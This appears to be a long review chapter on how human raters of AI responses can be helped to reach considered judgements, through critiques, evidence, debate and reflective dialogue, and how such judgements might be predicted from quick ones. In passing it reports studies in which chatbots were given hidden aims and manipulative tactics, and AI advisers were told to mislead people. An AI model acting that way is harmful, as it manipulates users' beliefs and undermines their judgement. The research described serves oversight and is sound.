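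The stock experiment suggests that when a trade-off has several parts, a little more care catches some mistakes, as long as people can still see the evidence. Developers should first find out whether raters' quick mistakes are random or shared. If they are random, more quick raters will do about as well as slower ones. If most raters overlook the same thing, the extra time is worth paying for, preferably with a task that makes them look at what they would otherwise miss.

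Quick judgements are a reasonable default for questions of taste. A developer who needs to know why a rater prefers one poem to another can ask after the rater has chosen, when explaining the choice can no longer influence the label. If people will live with the result for a long time, as with a poster or a company's name, asking them again a few weeks later is likely to be more informative than asking them to think harder on the day.

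The value of deliberation is hardest to measure in moral conflicts, because no later fact shows which judgement was right. Making raters wait longer probably doesn't help, and having them consider opposing reasons may change their answers without showing that the answers have improved. A developer can at most choose the reasons fairly, record which ones raters saw, and accept that raters may still disagree.

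A single comparison often contains more than one of these questions. Whether the company runs out of money in the seventh month is a question of fact, and how much that matters compared with tighter prose is a trade-off. Whether the review sounds too harsh is partly a matter of taste, and whether a reviewer owes the founder an unwelcome truth is a moral question. Twenty minutes with the cash table will settle the factual question but may not help with the moral one.

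## Helping raters reflect, and the risk of steering them

A rater with twenty minutes and a cash table still has to find the row that matters. An AI helper can point to it in seconds, so careful judgement takes less time, but the helper then also determines what the rater looks at. Researchers have tested or proposed several kinds of help.

| Help | What the rater sees | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
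| Critique | The response, with comments attached to quoted passages | Checks the comments, then rates the response |
| Evidence | Search results and quotations that bear on a claim | Decides whether the claim is true |
| Opposing arguments | Two AI systems arguing for different answers over several rounds | Picks an answer, sometimes after asking questions |
| Questions about criteria | Examples, then an AI model's guess at the rater's reasons | Accepts, corrects or adds to the guess |
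| Aims first | A question about what a good response should achieve | Writes an answer before comparing the responses |

### Critiques and evidence

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a language model's critiques found more flaws in answers, especially minor ones, than people without help, and they rated the answers lower. They also took slightly longer because they wrote more criticisms. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used, which could mean the critiques were good or that people accepted them too easily. The lower ratings don't show which is true, because a helper that only looks for faults can make any answer seem worse.

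*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used a stricter test. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what a critique should find. The contractors also recorded whether each critique invented bugs or complained about trivial ones. According to the summary by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

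For their own study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

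Showing raters only quoted evidence and search results, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. Where the AI's verdict was right, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, not a significant difference. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level where the AI was wrong.

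In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, with a verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

Another way to keep raters from copying an answer is to split up the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing an AI model's answers, while others saw the model's top two answers. Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong. Participants who answered the smaller parts seemed less likely to rely too much on the model, but where it was right, their accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with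 the top two answers and about 8 points lower than with no help.

### Two opposing arguments

An AI model that argues for a wrong verdict is less likely to mislead a rater who also hears the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over several rounds. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The researchers also ran each debate with the answers swapped, so that neither answer gained from its position. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in their review that such debates helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results. Later studies without a hidden text found that debate did not consistently beat having judges answer directly.

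Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical. They judged whether claims about the disease were true. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was right about half the time. Each session took about 11 minutes. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

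Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern on little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The 9-point difference between the final scores is uncertain. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, which gives a standard error of about 8 points.

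The debate group also started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If some of those judges were guessing, their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% when they answered again, even without a debate. Neither study had a retest group, so some of the apparent improvement could be ordinary instability in people's answers.

Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, in which raters saw two complete fact-checks with opposite verdicts. The debate didn't help raters when the AI's own verdict was right, or mislead them when that verdict was wrong. The researchers suggest raters may have ignored the debate.

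### Questions about the rater's own criteria

Evidence and debate can help a rater decide whether a claim is true, but not what a good review of a business plan is for. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) is a method for helping people work out such criteria. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested it on 21 people, who judged whether a simulated apple-picker behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. The procedure had five steps:

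1. The user looked at a few varied examples, judged whether each was respectful, and explained why.
2. A language model guessed which features the user was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The user said which of these mattered. If their idea of respect had changed, they could go through the examples again.
4. The system found the new example it was least sure about and asked the user to judge it.
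5. A language model read the whole conversation and predicted how the user would judge other examples.

To find the example for step 4, the system calculated

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that label. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so the system would ask about the first example.

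The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average. Users then labelled 50 scenes, and Blair and colleagues compared the model's predictions with some of these labels. Adjusted for how common each label was, the model's accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car. Their dialogues took about 18 minutes, and accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without (p = .05).

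These gains do not show that people reached better judgements. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper on IRDA, explains that the comparison version used answers the same person gave before reflecting. The full version therefore had more text to learn from, which could explain the improvement even if reflection changed nobody's mind.

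Users also labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the system suggests that picking up litter is respectful and the user adopts that idea, the system will predict the user's labels more accurately, partly because it influenced them. To check for this, researchers could collect labels before and after the dialogue, and have another group answer open questions without any suggestions.

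Asking raters to state their aims first is open in this way, because it doesn't give them any criteria. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, proposes that raters state their criteria before choosing, but does not test the idea. The proposal resembles Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, in which people endorsed rules before choosing between lotteries. But an aim such as "be helpful" would fit both reviews of the business plan, so the prompt won't help much unless the rater is specific.

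### Changing the question or training the rater

Developers can influence judgements without giving any opinion about the responses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they were trying to achieve, so that their choices would fit the assumptions of the algorithm learning from them.

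Participants compared short clips of a vehicle driving on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, earned one for each coin, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. A participant could sensibly compare the clips in at least two ways, by adding up the points earned during each clip or by calculating regret, the number of points the vehicle's decisions lost compared with the best possible route.

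For example, a vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so driving straight there would earn 45 points. In one clip, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends six moves from the goal. In another, it makes three moves straight towards the goal.

| Drive | Points in the clip | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins | −1 | −1 + 44 = 43 | 2 |
| Heads for the goal | −3 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |

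The first drive earns more points in the clip, but the second has lower regret. A person who only wants the vehicle to score well could choose either, depending on how they understand the question.

Showing people one of these numbers beside each clip, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices fit it better. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly towards points in the clip. In a version with random teleportation, a question meant to make people think about where the vehicle ended up significantly affected only how well their choices fitted regret, which the researchers had not intended. The experiments on wording and training had only nine or ten people in each group.

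Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could separate people's choices from their aims because they had taught the participants the scoring system. Nobody knows the scoring system that a rater applies to reviews of business plans. If training makes the rater choose B more often, the rater may have learned to express an existing concern for the founder or adopted the developer's taste for blunt reviews.

Asking a neutral question before and after training raters with specially worded questions can partly show what the training changed. A rater might choose A when asked which review is more encouraging, and B when asked which would help the founder more. If their answers to "Which do you prefer?" stay the same before and after, the special wording probably affected only how they answered the specially worded questions. If those answers change too, the rater may have learned something, formed a habit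 or changed their aims. A separate question about aims could narrow this down, but the training could influence that answer too. No test based only on what raters choose and say can fully separate these explanations.

### A helper can push in either direction

A helper that can correct a rater's mistake can often also talk the rater out of a correct judgement. Both effects were large for the single adviser in the study by Rahman and colleagues. The figures below pool their results by whether the adviser argued for the right answer.

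| Adviser's position | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

The average hardly changed because the two effects nearly cancelled out. About half of the judges who had started with the right answer ended up with the wrong one when a wrong adviser disagreed with them.

These figures also suggest when a single adviser would be better than a debate. If the adviser is right a share q of the time, judges' final accuracy would be roughly

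0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This reaches the 70% that Rahman and colleagues found for debate when q is about 0.7. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79%. The calculation assumes the adviser's mistakes are spread evenly across questions and that it stays equally persuasive. On those assumptions, developers who have good reason to trust their helper would do better to let it give its opinion. But human raters are there partly to catch the AI's mistakes, and debate gives more protection when the helper can't be trusted.

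For a question of values, nobody can calculate q. Even on factual questions, people may not notice that a helper is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that was always right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to trust the better adviser more.

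Being right gave the adviser little advantage. In the first experiment, it persuaded people 76% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 82% when arguing for a false one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, true arguments did better only when people were already very confident. People who had feedback noticed that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

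A rater's own explanation is not a reliable check either. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. People missed 91% of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. The page did not show both responses side by side, and some people may have noticed something odd without reporting it. Even so, the reasons a rater gives fluently for a judgement may not be the reasons they made it.

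### Testing the safeguards

Balanced arguments have the best evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical judges showed similar patterns under both procedures. Debate still requires someone to choose which two positions the AI systems will defend. Two debaters could argue at length about reviews A and B without mentioning that the founder may already have a loan. Giving both sides equal space can also make a weak case look stronger than it is.

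Developers could randomly assign raters to different helpers. If 70% of raters choose B with one helper and 50% with another, then, apart from sampling error, at least 20% of raters would have answered differently with the other helper. Agreement between helpers is less informative, because AI models trained on similar data may have similar biases.

None of these experiments varied the AI model that helped human raters, though Carro and colleagues did vary AI judges. After a debate, panels of seven different AI judges discussed the question, and their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of copies of one model did not improve (50.9% before and 48.1% after). Using a variety of models therefore looks promising, but this is only indirect evidence about AI helpers. Discussion after a debate did not help human judges. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence worked better, with group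 accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

A comparison group without help shows how much the help changed raters' judgements. This group has to work at the same time as the aided group. In the later round by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters had improved by 7.6 points since the earlier round, so comparing new aided raters with old unaided ones would have attributed the effects of practice to the AI. The comparison group should also spend as long on the task as the aided group and answer twice. But even a well-matched group can't show whether the change was an improvement when the question has no correct answer.

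Checking a rater's judgement again later, without the helper, can reveal whether it depended on momentary pressure, but is less useful for detecting lasting influence. Wu cites earlier experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices between faces, which carried over into their later choices, and reversed their answers to political questions, which shifted their voting intentions. A rater might therefore repeat a planted preference a week later and sincerely regard it as their own.

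Researchers would learn more from the later check if they first gave half the raters a helper that argued for A and the other half one that argued for B. A week later, everyone would compare the reviews again with the same full information and no helper. If 30% of the first group and 80% of the second choose B at first, the helper's direction affects their choices. If the figures are 64% and 68% a week later, most of that influence has worn off. If they are still 30% and 80%, neither result should count as what raters would prefer on reflection. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards what they had done, and keep the labels from the first session out of training.

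### One aided judgement of the business plan

The rater's session could combine several kinds of help:

1. Before seeing either review, the rater writes down what a good one should do. They write: "Tell the founder what could sink the company while there is still time to fix it."
2. The rater reads both reviews and picks A. The software stores this momentary judgement before offering any help. Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding first reduced people's reliance on AI advice.
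3. The helper shows two figures from the plan, the bank balance and the monthly loss, without saying which review is better. The rater works out that the money will run out in the seventh month.
4. The helper presents the best case for each review. A has prose that the founder can show investors tomorrow. B warns about a shortfall that the founder may have missed.
5. The helper asks what would change the rater's mind. The rater says that B would matter less if the founder already had a loan. The helper searches the plan and reports that it doesn't mention one.
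6. The helper closes. The rater rereads their aim and both reviews, and picks B.
7. A week later, the rater compares the reviews again with the cash table but no helper, and still picks B.

The developer can now store B as a considered judgement, along with a record of everything the helper showed the rater. The record matters because the helper could have steered the rater without saying anything false. In step 3, it might have quoted the passage about the founder's successful sale of an earlier company instead of the cash figures. The rater might then have kept A, and repeated that choice a week later without looking at the table. A second helper that chose its own quotations could expose the omission, unless it overlooked the same two figures.

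## Predicting considered judgements from quick ones

A session like this could easily take half an hour, and a developer with 100,000 pairs of responses can't pay for one for every pair. The developer could instead run sessions for a few hundred pairs, collect quick picks for the rest, and train a program to predict what each rater would have chosen with more time. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the first direct attempt to make such predictions.

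One of their examples is a student looking for a video lecture. Clicks and likes mostly record quick reactions, but the student would rather know what someone thought after checking the lecture's sources. If checking takes five hours, nobody can collect millions of such opinions. Quick reactions still contain some of the same information, because a viewer who notices within 30 seconds that a lecture is inaudible will also rate it poorly after five hours.

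### Defining the task

Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gives to question q at time t. The value of t is 0 for a fast judgement, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. A program produces a prediction, ĥ(q, u, 2), of each slow judgement in a test set, and the aim is to minimise

error = average of [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

Suppose Alice decides, after some research, that a claim is 90% likely to be true. If we score predictions of her judgement by squared difference, a prediction of 70% has an error of 0.2², or 0.04, and a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.16. If people like Alice end at 90% half the time and at 30% the other half, the single prediction with the lowest average error is 60%. The error doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a prediction of 90% for Alice has an error of zero even if the claim is false.

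The researchers collected judgements on two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example, whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true.

| | Estimation | Political fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgement | First 15 seconds | First 30 seconds |
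| Medium judgement | Up to 60 seconds more | Up to 90 seconds more |
| Slow judgement | Up to 180 seconds more | Up to 360 seconds more |
| Online research | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Judgements | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

Most participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. They could finish early, so some "slow" judgements took less than 30 seconds.

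### Hiding the slow labels

Because participants gave all three judgements on each question, the researchers could simulate a dataset that takes less time to collect by hiding some judgements during training. Light hiding kept the slow judgement for 10% of person-question pairs. Heavy hiding kept it for only 3%, leaving fewer than 200 slow judgements for estimation and fewer than 80 for politics. Under heavy hiding, another 7% of pairs kept the fast and medium judgements, and the remaining 90% kept only the fast one. If everyone used the full time, the heavily reduced estimation data would take about 26 seconds per pair to collect, compared with 255 seconds for the complete data.

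For every slow judgement in the test set, the researchers also removed the same person's medium judgement and, 80% of the time, the fast one. The programs therefore usually had to predict a person's slow judgement without seeing that person's quick answer to the same question. A developer predicting whether the business-plan rater would switch from A to B has more information, because the rater's first pick is on record.

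Hierarchical regression, one of several methods the researchers compared, pools everyone's judgements of a question and estimates how they change with more time to think. It doesn't use the text of the question or information about who made each judgement. If the average rises from 55% to 65% to 75%, it predicts a slow judgement of about 75% for the next person.

The other methods come from collaborative filtering, which websites use to recommend films. Nearest neighbours finds people who gave similar answers to other questions. Matrix factorisation describes each person and each question with a few numbers learned from the data. Both treat the same person after 15 seconds and after four minutes as two different people. A neural network learned similar numbers but predicted the sequence of judgements, and a second version forced each sequence to follow a straight line.

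The table gives the squared errors. The last two rows describe programs that knew the correct answers, which the researchers included for comparison.

| Method | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, heavy hiding | Politics, all slow labels | Politics, heavy hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
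| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, straight line | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Truth, with people's average response | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Hierarchical regression reduced the error by 29% for estimation and 10% for politics, compared with always guessing 50%. When much of the data was hidden, the reductions were 17% and 7%. In the estimation task, the method therefore kept more than half of its advantage with data that would take about a tenth of the time to collect.

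A 29% reduction in squared error lowers the typical error only from about 37 percentage points to 31. The gains are also measured against a weak baseline, guessing 50%. A tougher baseline would predict that people stick to their quick judgement, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

They also did not report whether spending the same total time on complete sets of judgements for fewer questions would have worked better. Evans describes a pilot of a similar trade-off. For the same total cost of human work, a mix of quick and slower judgements gave better predictions than mostly the quickest ones. However, the pilot's programs predicted the correct answer or the fact-checkers' verdict, not what a particular participant would say.

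### The person, the average and the truth

The program that had the true answers and predicted that everyone would state them with full confidence did much worse than always predicting 50%. Its error was 57% higher for estimation and 77% higher for politics, because people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. If Alice gives a true statement a probability of 70%, a prediction of 100% is off by 30 points, while a prediction of 50% is off by 20.

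The other program that had the correct answers predicted the average probability people gave to true statements when a statement was true, and the average they gave to false statements when it was false. On politics, it beat every method that lacked the answers. A program that can check facts would therefore have an advantage, as long as it also learned how close people usually get to the truth. On estimation, hierarchical regression did better than this program without the answers, perhaps because other people's judgements show which questions mislead nearly everyone.

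But hierarchical regression predicts what people in general will think of the question and assigns that view to Alice, so its prediction isn't specific to her either. The target of a prediction can therefore be one person's considered judgement, the average considered judgement, or the truth, and a program can predict one of these well and another badly.

For example, suppose 100 raters compare the two reviews of the business plan, and 60 first pick A. After checking the cash table, 25 raters switch from A to B and 5 switch from B to A, so 60 now prefer B.

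| Prediction | Individual raters predicted correctly | Predicted share for B (actual share 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their first pick | 70 of 100 | 40% |
| Everyone picks B, which has the figures right | 60 of 100 | 100% |
| A random 60% pick B | About 52 of 100 | 60% |

The random prediction gets the average exactly right but is barely better than a coin toss for any one rater. Predicting no change is the most accurate for individual raters but misses the movement towards B, which is the bias the developer wanted to correct.

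A developer who trains one reward model for everybody mainly needs to predict the average considered judgement. A developer whose chatbot adapts to each user needs to predict individual judgements, as does anyone who claims that a particular rater would endorse B on reflection. Predicting which response is accurate is enough only if the rater's choice depends on accuracy alone. It would give the wrong answer for a rater who checks the figures and still prefers A.

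Language models' recent successes are often in predicting a group's average or matching an outside standard. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that Claude was off by about five percentage points when it predicted how willing people in a country think others are to act on climate change. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three AI models discussed papers submitted to an AI conference, and the discussion brought their ratings closer to the experts' verdicts. Neither result shows that a model could predict how one person's opinion would change.

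### Why the 2018 data were a poor test

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be good for testing predictions of slow judgements, partly because fast and slow judgements were too similar. Slow judgements were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. In the pilot, people's political fact-checking judgements moved from one side of 50% to the other in 12%, 11% and 5% of cases at the three successive stages. Without a retest baseline, we don't know how many of these changes came from reflection.

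More time did not always improve the judgements. In the pilot's political task, people tended to become more accurate but also much more confident, and their squared error against the truth tended to rise. A program that predicted these slow judgements perfectly would also have been overconfident.

Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Half of the participants in the main study answered five questions or fewer, too few to tell who knows more about science than sport. When the researchers ranked people on half of the estimation data and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. This helps explain why a method that ignored people's identities did so well. The researchers recommended collecting more answers per person, adding practice questions, and asking for responses that give more information than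 a probability.

The programs could not use the question text. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models the researchers tried fitted the training questions too closely. Hierarchical regression avoided this by ignoring the text, but it needs other people's judgements of the same question, so it cannot predict judgements of a new one.

A current language model could read the questions without special training, and repeating the study would be cheap because the data are public. However, the model might have memorized the fact-checkers' verdicts, which would help it more in predicting the truth than in predicting Alice's judgements.

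Both tasks had correct answers, which participants were trying to find, so the study did not test whether a program can predict what someone would prefer on reflection, although the definition of h(q, u, t) allows for this. The researchers had planned a third task that came closer, in which scientists would judge how useful a machine learning paper was for their own research, but volunteers provided too little data. Evans's talk lists a task in which people judge whether A or B is the better future direction.

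### Predicting a change of belief after a conversation

Language models can read the question and the arguments a person encounters, so they might succeed where the 2018 programs failed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated their belief again.

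Four language models predicted each person's second rating from the statement, the first rating and the conversation. People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down, so predicting no change would give an average error of the same size.

| Prediction | Average miss (points) | Correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.7 | None |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.6 | 0.38 |
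| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 15.9 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.6 | 0.44 |

Only GPT-4o did noticeably better than predicting no change, and its average error was just 9% smaller. The correlations show that the models could partly predict who would shift and in which direction. But many people hardly shifted, and predicting a shift for them increases a model's error. GPT-4o did better on squared error, which gives more weight to large shifts. Its squared error was roughly a fifth lower than that of predicting no change.

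Shen and colleagues also gave the models a profile of each person, including age, work, personality scores and moral values, but this hardly helped. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's rose noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

The second ratings are hard to call considered judgements, because in four of the six versions of the experiment the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as getting people to invest more money, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the chatbot used the person's profile to pursue a harmful aim (a correlation of 0.54), while all four models did worst when it used the profile to pursue a helpful one (0.18 to 0.34). People's beliefs may be easier to predict when someone is openly pushing them than when they are thinking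 something through.

The models also saw the whole conversation, including what the person said. A developer who wants to save the cost of deliberation needs a prediction before it takes place.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) uses a design that would allow a model to predict considered judgements from quick ones. Each of 391 people rated three statements on a five-point scale, read three Reddit messages about each, and rated the statements again. One statement was about using drugs such as Ozempic to lose weight. The researchers had chosen the messages beforehand, so a model could try to predict all 1,173 second ratings before anyone had read a message. As the title indicates, language models did not reproduce well how people's ratings changed.

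Other researchers use an online forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives a model the post and one reply and asks whether the poster awarded a delta. *Change My View?* (2026) asks Llama-3 models how likely the poster is to change their mind, and compares the forecasts with the base rate, the share of posters who change their minds. Without this comparison, a model could look accurate by always predicting the more common outcome.

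The second study also shows how a small choice of format can make forecasts less accurate. The model answers with a whole number k from 1 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability of (k − 1)/9, so the lowest two options are 0% and 11%. If 5% of posters changed their minds, the model could not give that base rate as its forecast. The researchers also tested forecasts that they had rescaled with a small amount of data, which can correct this problem. A delta records only that a poster found a reply persuasive, and the poster might no longer think so after checking its claims.

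*Capturing Opinion Shifts in Deliberative Discourse through Frequency-based Quantum deep learning methods* (2025) describes a program that predicts a person's later answers from their first answers and the content of a balanced presentation, which is almost the task a developer would want. But the data came from just over a hundred university participants, and the researchers added responses written by language models, so a good score could partly reflect one model's ability to predict another's responses.

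### Simulated deliberative polls

Deliberative polls offer better evidence of what people think after reflection. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a representative group answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issues and answers again. Researchers have tried to reproduce the results with personas, language models instructed to answer as a person with certain characteristics.

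In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought together 526 American voters. They gave each persona 13 facts about a real participant, such as age, party and income. The personas answered questions with and without a balanced briefing on policy. The table shows how hostility towards the opposing party changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

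| Group | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

A prediction of no change would miss the human result by 0.21. DeepSeek did about as well by barely changing its answers, and the other four models missed by between 0.71 and 1.21. GPT-5.1 got the direction of change wrong for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the real participants took part in structured deliberation and the personas only read a text.

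Wali and Tayyab then replaced the policy briefing with articles about topics such as pasta and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 among the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change among real people who had deliberated about policy. They conclude that policy content triggers the differences between the models. The result also shows that irrelevant text can move simulated opinions a long way, so simulations need a baseline, much as human raters do. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the policy briefing lowered hostility by 0.61 for Gemini and raised it by 1.25 for GPT-5.1.

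These personas were not given the real participants' first answers. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) supplied first answers in one version of their study, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, which simulated a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They created personas from 498 real survey records, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The personas read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated this with six recent models, including GPT-6-sol.

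Among real participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at first and 59.2% after the final three-day session. A prediction of no change would have been off by about two points. The simulated debates ended with support between 31% and 49%, depending on the model, so they were off by 10 to 29 points and all ended with the wrong majority.

When the researchers gave each persona its real counterpart's first answer, final support came to between 43% and 54%. This was closer to the real panel's final support, mostly because the personas took the side they were given, but still less accurate than predicting no change. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, so they did not lack information about the outcome.

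The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only the totals. Even an accurate simulation of the final percentages would not have shown that the models could predict individuals. In a separate test with Korean survey questions, the researchers found a sign that personas built from demographic facts are too uniform. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time.

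*DeliberationBench* (2026) instead uses deliberative polls to judge whether conversations with AI models influence real people in a healthy way. According to Shen and colleagues, opinions moved in the same direction after these conversations as in the polls. This suggests that talking to a model might sometimes work as a deliberation procedure, but it doesn't show that the model could have predicted the result without the conversation.

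### What is missing for ratings of AI responses

Very little of this work concerns preferences between AI responses. The PERSONAJUDGE method of He and colleagues has a similar format. It shows a language model examples of one rater's earlier choices, sometimes with the rater's reasons and a record of how they used the interface. The model first predicts whether the rater will have a preference, and then which response they will choose. But it predicts the judgement the rater gave, not the one they would endorse on reflection, so a perfect version would reproduce the rater's bias towards length or flattery.

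Chen and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Kirk and colleagues tested personalised models on PRISM participants who returned for a second round. Predicting considered judgements from quick ones requires later judgements, which returning participants could provide, but only if they also went through a deliberation procedure. Liang and colleagues simulated better-informed judgements of AI advice but did not test whether their simulated judge could predict how a particular person would react.

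A proper test would collect a quick and a considered judgement from the same raters on the same pairs. The program would predict the considered pick on pairs not used in training, given the two responses, the quick pick, and the rater's earlier judgements. It would have to be more accurate than either assuming that nobody switches or applying the average shift for similar pairs to every rater.

Researchers would also need a retest baseline to know how well any program could do. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building "digital twins", language models that imitate a person from their answers to hundreds of questions, provides one. When participants repeated some of the tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.72%. (For questions with a numerical answer, a near match earned partial credit.)

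A program could exceed this figure, because random errors affect both of a person's answers. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of error, two answers from the same person match 82% of the time, but a program that knew everyone's leaning would predict a single answer correctly 90% of the time.

In the earlier example, 23% of raters switched after deliberation and each answer had an 8% chance of error. Predicting no change would be right 77% of the time, and predictions based on perfect knowledge of the raters' considered leanings would be right 92% of the time. A program with 85% accuracy would therefore achieve about half of the possible improvement over predicting no change, which is hard to judge from the 85% figure alone.

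A program could also score well on accuracy without telling raters apart. If 90% of raters end up choosing B, predicting B for everyone is 90% accurate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore also measures whether the twins differ from each other in the same way as the real people do, and whether each twin reproduces its own person's pattern of answers across questions. For AI ratings, researchers could report how many switchers the program identified and how many raters it wrongly predicted would switch.

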